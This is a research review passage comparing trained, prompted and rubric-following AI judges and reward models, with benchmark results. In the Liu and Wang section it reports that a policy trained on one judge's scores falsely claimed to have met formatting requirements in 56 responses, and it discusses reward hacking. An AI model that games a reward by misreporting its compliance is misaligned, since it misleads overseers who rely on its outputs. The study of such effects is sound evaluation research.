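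On ProcessBench's olympiad problems, fine-tuning raised the F1 of a 14-billion-parameter model from 72.8 to 87.3, and that of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 5.0 to 76.3. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish with a usable verdict. The share of the smallest model's outputs without one fell from 51% to 1%.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared two filters for the critiques. One required every step's verdict to match its label, and the other checked only the last verdict against the final answer. The second filter kept about twice as many critiques but produced a substantially worse verifier.

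They also tried different instructions, but only on the models before fine-tuning. On a set of competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 was 55.5 when asked for a single verdict, 69.0 when asked for the first wrong step and 36.6 when asked for a verdict on every step, although all three instructions asked about correctness. Fine-tuning raised F1 to 73.2, which is 17.7 points above the first instruction but only 4.2 above the second, so a better prompt could have provided most of the improvement. For the 14-billion-parameter model on the same problems, fine-tuning still added 9.1 points over the best instruction.

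ThinkPRM was trained only on math but transferred to other subjects, beating the scalar verifier by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. It was still checking for correctness, so this does not show that a prompt could give it a different objective. Training on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 improved its results in math and made them somewhat worse in other subjects.

### A list of criteria that never changes

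*Reward Reasoning Model* is a less obvious case because its prompt contains what looks like a rubric. The prompt instructs the judge to prioritize whether an answer follows the user's instruction, then consider helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. For harmful requests, safety comes first. The judge should also ignore the order of the two answers and not prefer one merely for being longer.

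This list was the same for all 420,000 training pairs, so the argument about GenRM's single question applies to it too. The labels followed several standards. Some came from GPT-4o's choices between answers, and others from a program that checked answers to questions with known solutions. The prompt did not distinguish these standards, so the judge had to infer from the question and answers which one applied. During training, the judge received a reward of +1 for picking the labeled winner and −1 otherwise.

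The 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with preferred answers. GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, scored 86.7, and the best scalar model scored 94.3. A judge trained on the same data to answer without reasoning scored 90.4 overall, but only 90.9 on the reasoning questions, where the 32-billion-parameter version scored 98.3. The list stayed the same in all of these tests, so the results don't show what would happen if a user moved accuracy to the top or deleted harmlessness.

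Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict can also make a judge's stated reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, saw a similar decline in the share of human evaluators' reasons that a judge also gave. Rewarding the judge for matching those reasons as well as for its verdict raised that share from 25% to 37%.

### Training the same judge under different prompts

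Mahdavi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that labels can override the wording of a prompt. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, in separate runs with two prompts, one from the corpus and a stricter one from a system built for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the results on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that were correct, recall is the share of correct proofs that were accepted, and F1 combines the two.

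| Prompt | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus prompt | None | 22.9 | 100.0 | 37.2 |
| Olympiad prompt | None | 57.6 | 87.1 | 69.3 |
| Corpus prompt | Reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 94.6 | 68.8 |
| Olympiad prompt | Reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 95.8 | 65.4 |

Training reduced the F1 gap between the judge with the lenient prompt and the judge with the strict prompt from 32 points to about 3. The lenient judge became stricter and the strict judge became more lenient, as we would expect if training on the same labels moved both toward the same standard.

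Mahdavi and colleagues consider this an advantage because the result depends less on finding a good prompt. It might be a disadvantage for someone who wants to make a trained judge stricter by rewriting its instructions. However, the two judges were each tested only with their own prompt, so these results do not show how either would respond to the other's prompt.

In another test, Mahdavi and colleagues did change the prompt after training. They took the judge trained with the corpus prompt and gave it a rubric for each problem, though it had not seen these rubrics in training. Its F1 rose from 68.8 to 73.4, the best result in the comparison. On 19 hard problems with numerical answers, where the rubric was just the expected answer, precision rose from 62.6% to 99.3%. So the trained judge could still use new information in its prompt.

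But the trained judge accepted only 21% of the solutions with the right answer, while the same model with the same prompt and rubric had accepted 77% before training. Training on proofs had apparently made the judge apply a stricter standard than having the right answer, and supplying the answer did not undo that. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a bad argument can still reach the right answer. The rubric also described what a correct solution should contain but kept correctness as the aim, so the test is only a partial substitute for retargeting.

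### Trained and prompted verifiers in 2026

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Mathematicians read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction could fix. Kong and colleagues then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a verifier with GRPO on about 2,000 of these assessments. A second model compared each of the verifier's critiques with the experts' analysis and set the reward. Like GenRM's reference solutions, the expert analysis never appeared in the verifier's prompt.

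Each judge was tested on 94 proofs kept out of training. Balanced F1 combines the share of valid proofs accepted with the share of invalid proofs rejected. Each trained version in the table adds one change to the version above it, except the second, which replaces the first version's reward.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
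| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, prompted | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert assessments added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| About 1,200 repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
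| Eight checks per proof, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The full system beat GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points. Three of those points came from checking each proof eight times, which a prompted judge could also do, so 8.5 points is a fairer estimate of the advantage from training. The test was small. The training data also included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so the result is better evidence about new proofs than about new problems.

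The middle rows show how much the mix of labels in the training examples affects the verifier's strictness. After training on additional expert assessments, mostly of flawed proofs, the verifier accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding repaired proofs to the training data raised that share to 81.4%.

GPT-5.5's errors suggest that a prompt might also have shifted the threshold for rejecting a proof. On the full set of 888 proofs, it wrongly rejected valid ones 95 times, and 94 of those rejections were too strict, for example because it treated a conventional omission as a real error. It could probably recognize these omissions but judged them more harshly than the experts did. Clearer instructions about which errors are fatal might have helped, but the comparison varied the training and the number of checks, not the wording of the prompt.

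Developers can also use labels to improve a prompt. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes an automated search for better judge prompts that used 250 labeled examples and improved precision by 3.8% on average. Kong and colleagues' training added 17.6 points of balanced F1 before the repeated checks, but it used more than ten times as many examples and a different task. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to improve the prompt of one copy of a model and the weights of another.

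## Verifiers trained to read their criteria from the prompt

GenRM and similar verifiers received the same instruction in every training example. To train a judge to use the criteria in its prompt, developers vary the criteria across training examples and make the correct verdict depend on them. The criteria may come from a person, a language model or a set of example comparisons, and their source affects who can change them after training.

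### Criteria from a person

*Prometheus* (2023) describes an early judge of this kind. Its prompt contains an instruction, a response to grade, a reference answer that deserves the top score, and a rubric that names one criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge is prompted to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general", and then give a whole-number score.

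The training data contained 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 pieces of feedback from GPT-4. According to *Prometheus*, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on this data could apply rubrics it had never seen, such as whether a child could read the response. But the reference answer in the prompt may make the judge harder to adapt to a new rubric. If a user changes the rubric from detail to brevity but keeps a long reference answer, the prompt contains two conflicting standards.

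*SALMON* (2023) applied a similar idea to a reward model for training other models. A language model wrote two responses to a prompt and picked the better one according to a principle written by a person. These choices trained a reward model that reads a principle and scores a response under it. One aim was to counter reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Because the reward model reads principles, developers can respond to such behavior by adding a principle against it. Yu and colleagues note that SALMON's developers released neither the reward model nor its training data, and did not systematically test how well it adapted to new principles.

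### RewardAnything and its test on unseen principles

Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything, a judge based on Qwen3-8B, to fill that gap. They compiled 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. One is to prefer clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for a new benchmark, RABench.

RewardAnything reads a principle, a question and a list of answers. It reasons about them, scores each answer and ranks the whole list in a single pass. Training uses GRPO, with this reward for each evaluation the judge writes:

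reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks, among other things, that the evaluation includes reasoning, that a program can read it, and that its scores and ranking agree. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with a reference evaluation made under the same principle, and penalizes large mistakes more than small ones. If the reference scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a worse error than swapping the last two. Only the accuracy part depends on the principle, through the reference evaluation.

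Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the references. Each model scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the longest list of answers whose order enough models agreed on, for example three of the four. Nobody checked the roughly 4,000 training examples made this way. For RABench, two people reviewed every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which give about 31,800 pairs of answers. The table shows how often different evaluators ordered those pairs correctly.

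| Evaluator | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, the best scalar reward model tested | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, trained by supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% |

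Training added 10.6 points on principles that were not in the judge's training data, which brought a small model close to GPT-4.1. In the last row, however, supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the judge nine points worse than the model it started from. Yu and colleagues suspect that it memorized the examples. Training on varied criteria is not enough to produce a judge that can apply new ones, because the training method also matters. When RewardAnything skipped its reasoning, accuracy fell to 73.9%.

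FsfairX learned a single standard from people's choices and had no training in following principles, yet it ordered 71.4% of the pairs correctly. A general sense of quality is probably enough to order many of the pairs correctly, whatever the principle. RewardAnything's score of 81.9% therefore doesn't measure how often it would follow a principle that conflicted with its learned default.

The reference rankings also limit the test. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped produce the rankings they were scored against, so their scores may be too high. RewardAnything learned from rankings by the same four models, and part of its improvement may come from learning how those models interpret a principle. If all four took "encouraging tone" to mean frequent praise, a judge that rewarded praise would score well even if the principle's author meant something else. The human review would catch only some of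 these cases, because the reviewers approved or rejected finished rankings instead of making their own. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.57. The consensus rule and the review also removed disputed cases, where a principle is likely to be hardest to apply.

Yu and colleagues also gave the trained judge different principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, which sets concise, correct answers against detailed, wrong ones. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle mentioned only accuracy, and 81.6% when length was used only to break ties. It did notably worse when length and accuracy had equal weight. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unclear priorities, but a judge that followed the principle faithfully would also do worse, since a long, wrong answer earns some credit under that principle.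 Asking for "accurate and detailed" answers could work less well than asking for good ones, and the best results came from rules about which goal takes priority when they conflict.

In a case study, Yu and colleagues trained a policy using only a principle, 2,000 prompts and RewardAnything's scores. The principle, which was not among the original 200, was to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and refuse gently, offering an alternative where possible. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B, the trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused most unsafe ones, and offered more alternatives. GPT-4.1 also judged the trained policy's general writing better than that of the original model and of a policy trained with a leading scalar reward model.

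The developers got this behavior without collecting preferences or retraining the judge. But they trained only one policy with RewardAnything, toward a style that the judge might have scored highly even without the principle. Training a second policy under a contrasting principle, such as one requiring blunt one-sentence refusals, would have shown how much of the change came from the principle.

### Criteria from a model

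Writing a good principle for every kind of question takes work, so some developers train a model to do it. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from Liu and colleagues, reads a question x and a set of answers y, writes principles for that case, and then critiques the answers by them:

principles = p(x, y; θ)

grades = r(x, y, principles; θ)

Both steps use the same weights θ. The principles replace the criteria c in the earlier formula r(x, y; c, θ), but they are no longer an independent input. Substituting the first line into the second shows that, apart from sampling randomness, the grades depend only on the question, the answers and θ.

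An early experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that the choice of principles could affect accuracy. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test case, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% in the same three conditions. Part of the gain may come from the filter's use of the correct verdicts for the test cases.

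In the first stage of training, rejective fine-tuning, the model writes several evaluations of each case, and the developers discard those whose grades don't match the label, along with cases the model always gets right. For some evaluations, they include the best answer in the prompt as a hint, which sometimes leads the model to take shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, GRPO, an evaluation of several answers gets a reward of +1 if it gives the labeled best answer the highest grade and −1 otherwise. Both stages select principles by whether the grades that follow them agree with the label, and neither checks whether the principles are sensible.

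Because the judge can write new principles on each run, adding up grades from repeated runs combines several standards as well as several critiques. A second model, the meta reward model, predicts which runs reached a correct verdict, and the system discards the lower-rated half. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks with a single run, 71.0 with 32 runs, and 72.8 when the meta reward model filtered those runs. Without writing principles, it scored 67.5 with a single run. A judge that the developers trained on the same base model to compare pairs of answers scored 67.8, and GPT-4o scored 71.3.

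The meta reward model, a scalar model trained on right and wrong verdicts, also gives the weights more control over the standard because its output determines which sets of principles count. Yu and colleagues object that this leaves too little room for differences in what people want.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with them. To make training data, the researchers showed a language model a prompt and two responses, told it which response was preferred, and asked for a rubric that explained the preference. Each rubric contained hard rules (explicit requirements such as a word limit) and principles (broader qualities such as sound reasoning). The same language model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the known preference. They used the resulting data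 to train the rubric writer and the judge, together called Rubric-RM. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 on their benchmarks, compared with 53.8 to 61.7 for three families of 7-billion-parameter judges trained without rubrics.

In Rubric-RM, the rubric writer and the judge learned separately by imitation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair to work together in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with similar fine-tuning, then alternates between training the judge on rubrics from a fixed writer and training the writer with the judge fixed. In both steps, the main reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also gets a smaller formatting reward for addressing every criterion.

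The judge is trained first because an unreliable judge makes the writer's reward noisy. If the judge reaches the right verdict 60% of the time with a certain rubric, the variance of the reward is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 90%, it is 0.09. The chance of a correct verdict also varies between rubrics, which adds noise to the writer's training.

Xu and colleagues describe the rubric in Rubric-ARM as a "latent action", an intermediate step with no label of its own. Its wording affects training only through the verdict that follows. Criteria can therefore be readable without being set from outside the model. A person can notice a bad criterion in a rubric, but the rubric writer's weights produced it, and the same weights will produce the rubric for the next prompt. Changing the rubrics in general requires more training or new instructions that the rubric writer follows.

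In Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, one model passes the rubric to another as text, so a user could replace it on the way. But their training gives little assurance that the judge would follow the replacement. The filter behind Rubric-RM removed every rubric that led away from the labeled preference, so its judge rarely had to choose between the rubric and that preference. In Rubric-ARM, a judge loses the accuracy reward if it faithfully applies a bad rubric and picks the wrong answer, but earns it if it disregards the rubric and picks the preferred answer. Both judges may have learned to use a rubric as a clue to what people usually prefer.

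In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) measured how rewarding correct verdicts affects the rubrics. Their system, ReVeR, also has a rubric writer and a judge. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the training rubrics from the instruction alone. Preference labels only determined which examples to keep. Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further with GRPO, rewarding rubrics that led the judge to score the preferred response higher.

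This second stage made ReVeR slightly more accurate and its rubrics less faithful to the task. Average accuracy on preference benchmarks rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. On instruction-following prompts, agreement with expert-written rubrics fell from an F1 of 46.3 to 38.1, though it remained above Rubric-ARM's 34.9. The reward explains much of the change. Two responses that meet the same number of hard rules can tie, and the rubric writer received no reward for a tie. Principles make ties less likely because ReVeR's judge scores them from 0 to 100. The share of hard rules in these rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, as general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

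### Criteria from examples

It can be easier to pick the better of two answers than to explain the choice. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model that takes its standard from N example comparisons in its input. Each comparison has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the new answer to score follows them. The model is a scalar reward model, since it outputs numbers and no critique, but a user can change its standard by swapping the examples, without changing the weights.

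For each answer, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. For two answers a and b, these give

μ = sigmoid(u(a) − u(b))

τ = softplus(s(a)) + softplus(s(b)) + 1, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The posterior mean μ is the estimated probability that a is better than b, given the examples. The concentration τ is the model's confidence in that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution over the possible values of that probability. If μ is 0.88, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.13 when τ is 5 and 0.05 when τ is 50.

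The training loss favors a high μ for the labeled preference but penalizes the model for moving far from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty has weight λ/N, so it is weaker when there are more examples. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the best value of μ is 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for 16 examples. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing μ toward 1 in both cases.

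A version built on Qwen3-4B averaged 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. Ordinary scalar reward models did not improve when Hong and colleagues gave them the same examples, so the new model's ability to use them came from training. But even with 64 examples, the new model scored about the same on this benchmark as two evaluators that were given none: one of the ordinary reward models (70.2%) and Qwen3-4B prompted as a judge (70.3%).

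A test with reversed labels gives stronger evidence that examples can change the model's standard. Hong and colleagues flipped the labels so that the examples favored the more harmful or dishonest answers, then scored the model on new pairs against the flipped preference. Accuracy rose with more examples, reaching up to 89%. A fixed reward model that agreed with the original labels 90% of the time would agree with the reversed ones only 10% of the time.

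The model could also follow a mixed standard. In a test on moral dilemmas, Hong and colleagues flipped only some of the labels. If 30% of the examples favored the opposite choice, a perfectly calibrated model would make the opposite choice on 30% of new pairs. The average gap between these two shares was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for a prompted Qwen3-4B. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, removing the penalty from the loss raised the average gap from 10 points to 25.

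Hong and colleagues started from base models that had not yet been trained as assistants, to avoid preferences left over from that training. This may have made the model easier to steer. The same method might work less well on a model with stronger default preferences.

Examples can also be ambiguous in a way that a written rule is not. If the preferred answers are both more accurate and longer, the model could learn to favor either quality. The same problem arises when reward models learn from preference labels, but the user can replace a few misleading examples in a prompt without retraining the model.

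Hong and colleagues also used the model's scores to train a small policy on math problems, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as the examples. The policy reached 53.8% on a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, up from 37.2% before training. Policies trained with a program that checked final answers scored 50.4%, and those trained with an ordinary scalar reward model scored 51.4%. With λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the new method reached only 50.2%, so its advantage depended on the choice of λ.

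### The same rule and opposite verdicts

A judge that gives the wrong verdict under a rubric may be applying a different standard, or it may lack the skill to apply the right one. Liu and Wang describe a case where it is easy to tell which. A user asked for a college recommendation that used the letter p at least 15 times. Response A used it 16 times and response B used it 13 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote a hard rule requiring at least 15, but ReVeR preferred A and Rubric-ARM preferred B.

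ReVeR's judge ran a short program to count the letters and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the responses. It stated the rule correctly but miscounted, and it chose B in all six runs, three with each order of the responses. Its explanations conflicted. In one order it marked only B as meeting the requirement, and in the other it marked both as failing, with B closer.

Rewriting the rubric would probably not help Rubric-ARM here because the rule is already clear, but giving the judge a way to count would. The case also makes reversal rates harder to interpret. If someone changed the rule to "fewer than 15" and a judge that cannot count kept its verdict, the judge would appear to have ignored the rubric. A fair test of retargeting therefore needs criteria that the judge can apply reliably.

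ReVeR also puts part of the standard in ordinary code. The judge scores each response separately, and a fixed formula combines its verdicts:

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Each principle gets at most 100 points, so the second part is always below 1 and better style cannot make up for a broken rule. In the counting case, A scored 3.10 and B scored 2.00, which means A met three hard rules and B met two. To change the priority of rules over style, a developer would edit the formula and leave the prompt and the weights unchanged.

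Weak checking by a judge can affect a policy trained on its scores. Liu and Wang trained policies with several reward models and tested them on 541 prompts with strict formatting requirements. The policy trained with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's verdicts explicitly claimed to have met the requirements in 56 responses, compared with one for the original model. However, it met all of them on only 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1% for the original model. Such claims may sway a judge that only reads the response, but they don't affect a program that checks the requirements.

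### Rubrics that the judge can revise

Long tasks make it harder to write all the criteria in advance. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to supervise an AI agent as it writes code, trains models and submits predictions in data science competitions. The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions and tools but not fine-tuned for this task, so it is a prompted judge, not a hybrid verifier. *ADAPRA* shows how far developers can take rubrics as an input, but it provides no evidence about how fine-tuning affects a judge's response to them.

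The reviewer starts with 19 rubrics. Naik and colleagues found most of them by having a language model compare stronger and weaker attempts at 38 easier competitions and group the behaviors that seemed to explain the difference. One rubric requires the agent to compare its first working solution with at least one stronger type of model. At regular intervals, the reviewer estimates the probability that the agent has satisfied each rubric and how important the rubric is at that stage. The agent receives feedback only on rubrics with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6.

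The reviewer can open the agent's files and run its own checks, so it can catch errors that don't appear in the agent's account of its work. In one competition, a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence, and the agent labeled all 158,538 clips "unknown" without recording any sign of a problem. The reviewer found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, traced the error to the path, and told the agent how to fix it.

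On the easier competitions, the agent's best of five attempts ranked at the 44.5th percentile on average with a standard setup that started afresh each time. Keeping the agent's files between attempts raised this to 60.8, and adding the reviewer raised it to 69.0. The original rubrics also worked on harder competitions, and letting the reviewer adapt them improved the results further.

The reviewer can add, rewrite or retire rubrics for the competition at hand, but it can add one only after running a check for it. In a competition to predict house prices, it added a rubric for predictions that varied much less than the real prices, a sign that the agent's model was pulling extreme values toward the average. The changes carry over to later attempts at the same competition but not to other competitions.

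A person could edit the text of these rubrics, but the reviewer can edit it too. The reviewer has no access to competition scores or correct answers, so it has to judge for itself whether a change is an improvement. A series of reasonable-looking revisions could move the rubrics away from their original aim. The system records a reason whenever the reviewer retires a rubric, which would help a person trace how a requirement disappeared.

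## Experiments that change the rubric and leave the weights alone

The most direct way to measure how much a judge's standard depends on its prompt is to change the rubric, keep the weights and answers fixed, and count the verdicts that change. Verdicts should change only when the rubric's meaning does, not when it is merely reworded. A judge that samples its output can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt.

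A full experiment would therefore repeat each judgment under the same rubric, a reworded rubric and a reversed one. Suppose a judge changes 4 verdicts in 100 when the prompt is repeated, 10 when the rubric is reworded and 60 when it is reversed. Then about 50 of the 60 changes reflect the new meaning, an estimate that requires the first two numbers.

### Reversing the criterion or the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, which reported the low reversal rates of 16.8% and 32.2%, tested a prompted judge on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The judge, a small open model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer met a single criterion. The researchers used 1,000 conversations with answers from two other small models, Gemma and LLaMA. A fourth model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, and the researchers checked the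 rewrites by hand.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Answers by Gemma | Answers by LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The judge very often rejected an answer under both criteria but almost never accepted one under both. This looks more like a general tendency to answer "violated" than a fixed preference for certain content.

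Some of the double rejections may be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. A correct verdict is certain to reverse only if the second criterion is the exact negation of the first, so that every answer satisfies one or the other. The study counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, and checking that the meaning was reversed might not catch this problem.

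In a second test, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of cases, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest.

These counts imply that the judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it was right about 60% of the time. Two independent verdicts at those rates would change in the right direction in about 36% of pairs, close to the observed 37.7%. A judge only slightly better than chance would therefore produce the low figure even with no tendency to repeat its first verdict. So would test answers from Mistral-7B that often failed to satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves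 considerable randomness in the output, and the study has no repeat runs to show how often the judge's verdict changed on the same input.

Other evidence points to a lack of ability. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on single yes-or-no criteria from instruction-following benchmarks. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on violated criteria, for which guessing gives 50%. On the easier part of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65%, while two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, scored about 90%. On the harder part, GPT-4o scored 56% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 85%, although o3 had helped to set the reference labels. An unchanged verdict may mean only that the judge could not apply the criterion, as with the judge that miscounted the letter p.

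*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also describes small classifiers trained to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. On criteria kept out of training, their balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Criteria that the judge marked as violated tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail". So the verdicts did depend heavily on the criterion, even though reversing it often had no effect. The classifiers may have succeeded partly because some criteria are harder to meet. Most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose, for example, and a classifier can learn that even if the judge is not at fault.

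### Adding criteria

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a later study with much stronger judges, found that verdicts depended almost entirely on the rubric. The researchers invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with two planted security problems, and used reports of the kind an AI agent would write after inspecting them. Of the 72 reports in the first experiment, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed problem or an invented one. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all prompted. They answered "Yes" or "No" to each check on a list, and a report passed only if every answer was "Yes".

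One rubric had six checks per system, written by hand with the planted problems in mind. Another had twelve, which Opus wrote from only a description of the system. Sonnet caught every flawed report with either rubric, but its results on the correct reports differed greatly between the two.

| What the judge received | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| No criteria, only a request for "Pass" or "Fail" | 100% with all three judges |
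| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% to 100%, depending on the judge |
| Twelve model-written checks | 0% to 4.2%, depending on the judge |
| Three general qualities scored from 1 to 5, with a pass only at 5 | 12.5% with Haiku, 56.2% with Sonnet, 79.2% with Opus |

The model-written checks failed correct reports for leaving out things the task did not require. One check tested whether the report recommended turning off anonymous access to a storage folder, although the reports were only supposed to identify problems and someone else was responsible for fixing them.

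Changing the format of the checks had little effect here. When Sonnet read the checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 97.9% of correct reports with the hand-written checks and 4.2% with the model-written ones.

The last row of the table is the exception. Its scale covered how well the inventory supported the report's claims, how complete the report was, and whether a reader could act on it. The prompt didn't define a 5, so each judge used a learned default for what earns the top score. These defaults differed enough to move the pass rate by 67 points between models of the same generation from the same company. The cut-off mattered as much as the judge. When a 3 was enough to pass, Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports that had missed a problem. It passed 58.3% when the cut-off was 4 and none when it was 5.

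Without criteria, the judges mostly did not penalize omissions. All three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a problem, Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%. The prompt did retarget the judges in a limited sense, since the hand-written checks changed this behavior without any training, and the model-written checks made the same judges reject correct reports they had all accepted.

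Asgari and colleagues repeated the comparison on RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers and summaries in which people had marked claims that the source did not support. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the responses that people considered faithful. It passed 77.5% with three general checks on faithfulness and 41.2% with ten. The longer list raised the share of unfaithful responses that Sonnet caught only from 88.1% to 95.0%. One check prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supported, and that check by itself failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. The human annotators had accepted light inference, which is hard to avoid when an answer draws on several passages.

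Format did matter on this dataset. Sonnet passed 75.0% of faithful responses when the same ten checks were written as a paragraph instead of a checklist. With a checklist, one borderline "No" is enough to reject a response, whereas a judge giving a single overall verdict can pass a response despite a small doubt.

### Why the two results differ

In the HealthBench test, each verdict concerns one criterion, whereas a report in the cloud-security test must satisfy all of them. If twelve checks each passed 77% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 4% would pass all twelve (0.77^12 ≈ 0.04). The pass rate can therefore fall by more than 90 points while the judge still answers "Yes" to most checks. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one "No" per report under another model-written rubric, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%, though the judge's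 answers were the same. The program that combined the answers set this part of the standard, so neither the prompt nor the weights had to change.

The edits also differed in kind. Asgari and colleagues compared rubrics with different requirements, and most of the added checks had clear answers. A judge can report that a recommendation is missing without approving anything it would otherwise reject, but a reversed medical criterion may require it to count bad advice as a success. Reversal is therefore the harder test of whether a prompt can override a judge's default, and nobody applied it to the Claude judges.

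Errors in building the test data affect the two studies unequally. In one, Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria and the reversed answers, so its mistakes are counted as the judge's. In the cloud-security test, the flaws were known in advance, and rerunning the same rubric changed at most 3.2% of the judge's answers.

Model strength probably explains much of the rest. Qwen2.5-7B was right only about 60% of the time with an ordinary criterion, so its 16.8% is weak evidence of how a capable judge would handle a reversed one. The three Claude judges agreed on 97% to 98% of individual checks, but they belong to one family, and models from different developers may agree less.

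On this evidence, a strong prompted judge follows concrete criteria closely, even when they overturn the verdict it would have given without them. It is less clear whether it would do so when the criteria contradict its usual standard for a good answer. Neither study tested a hybrid verifier, because neither used a judge fine-tuned to follow rubrics. Hong and colleagues did test a trained evaluator by reversing example labels, but it was a scalar model that learned its standard from examples in the prompt.

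### Rubrics revised by a model

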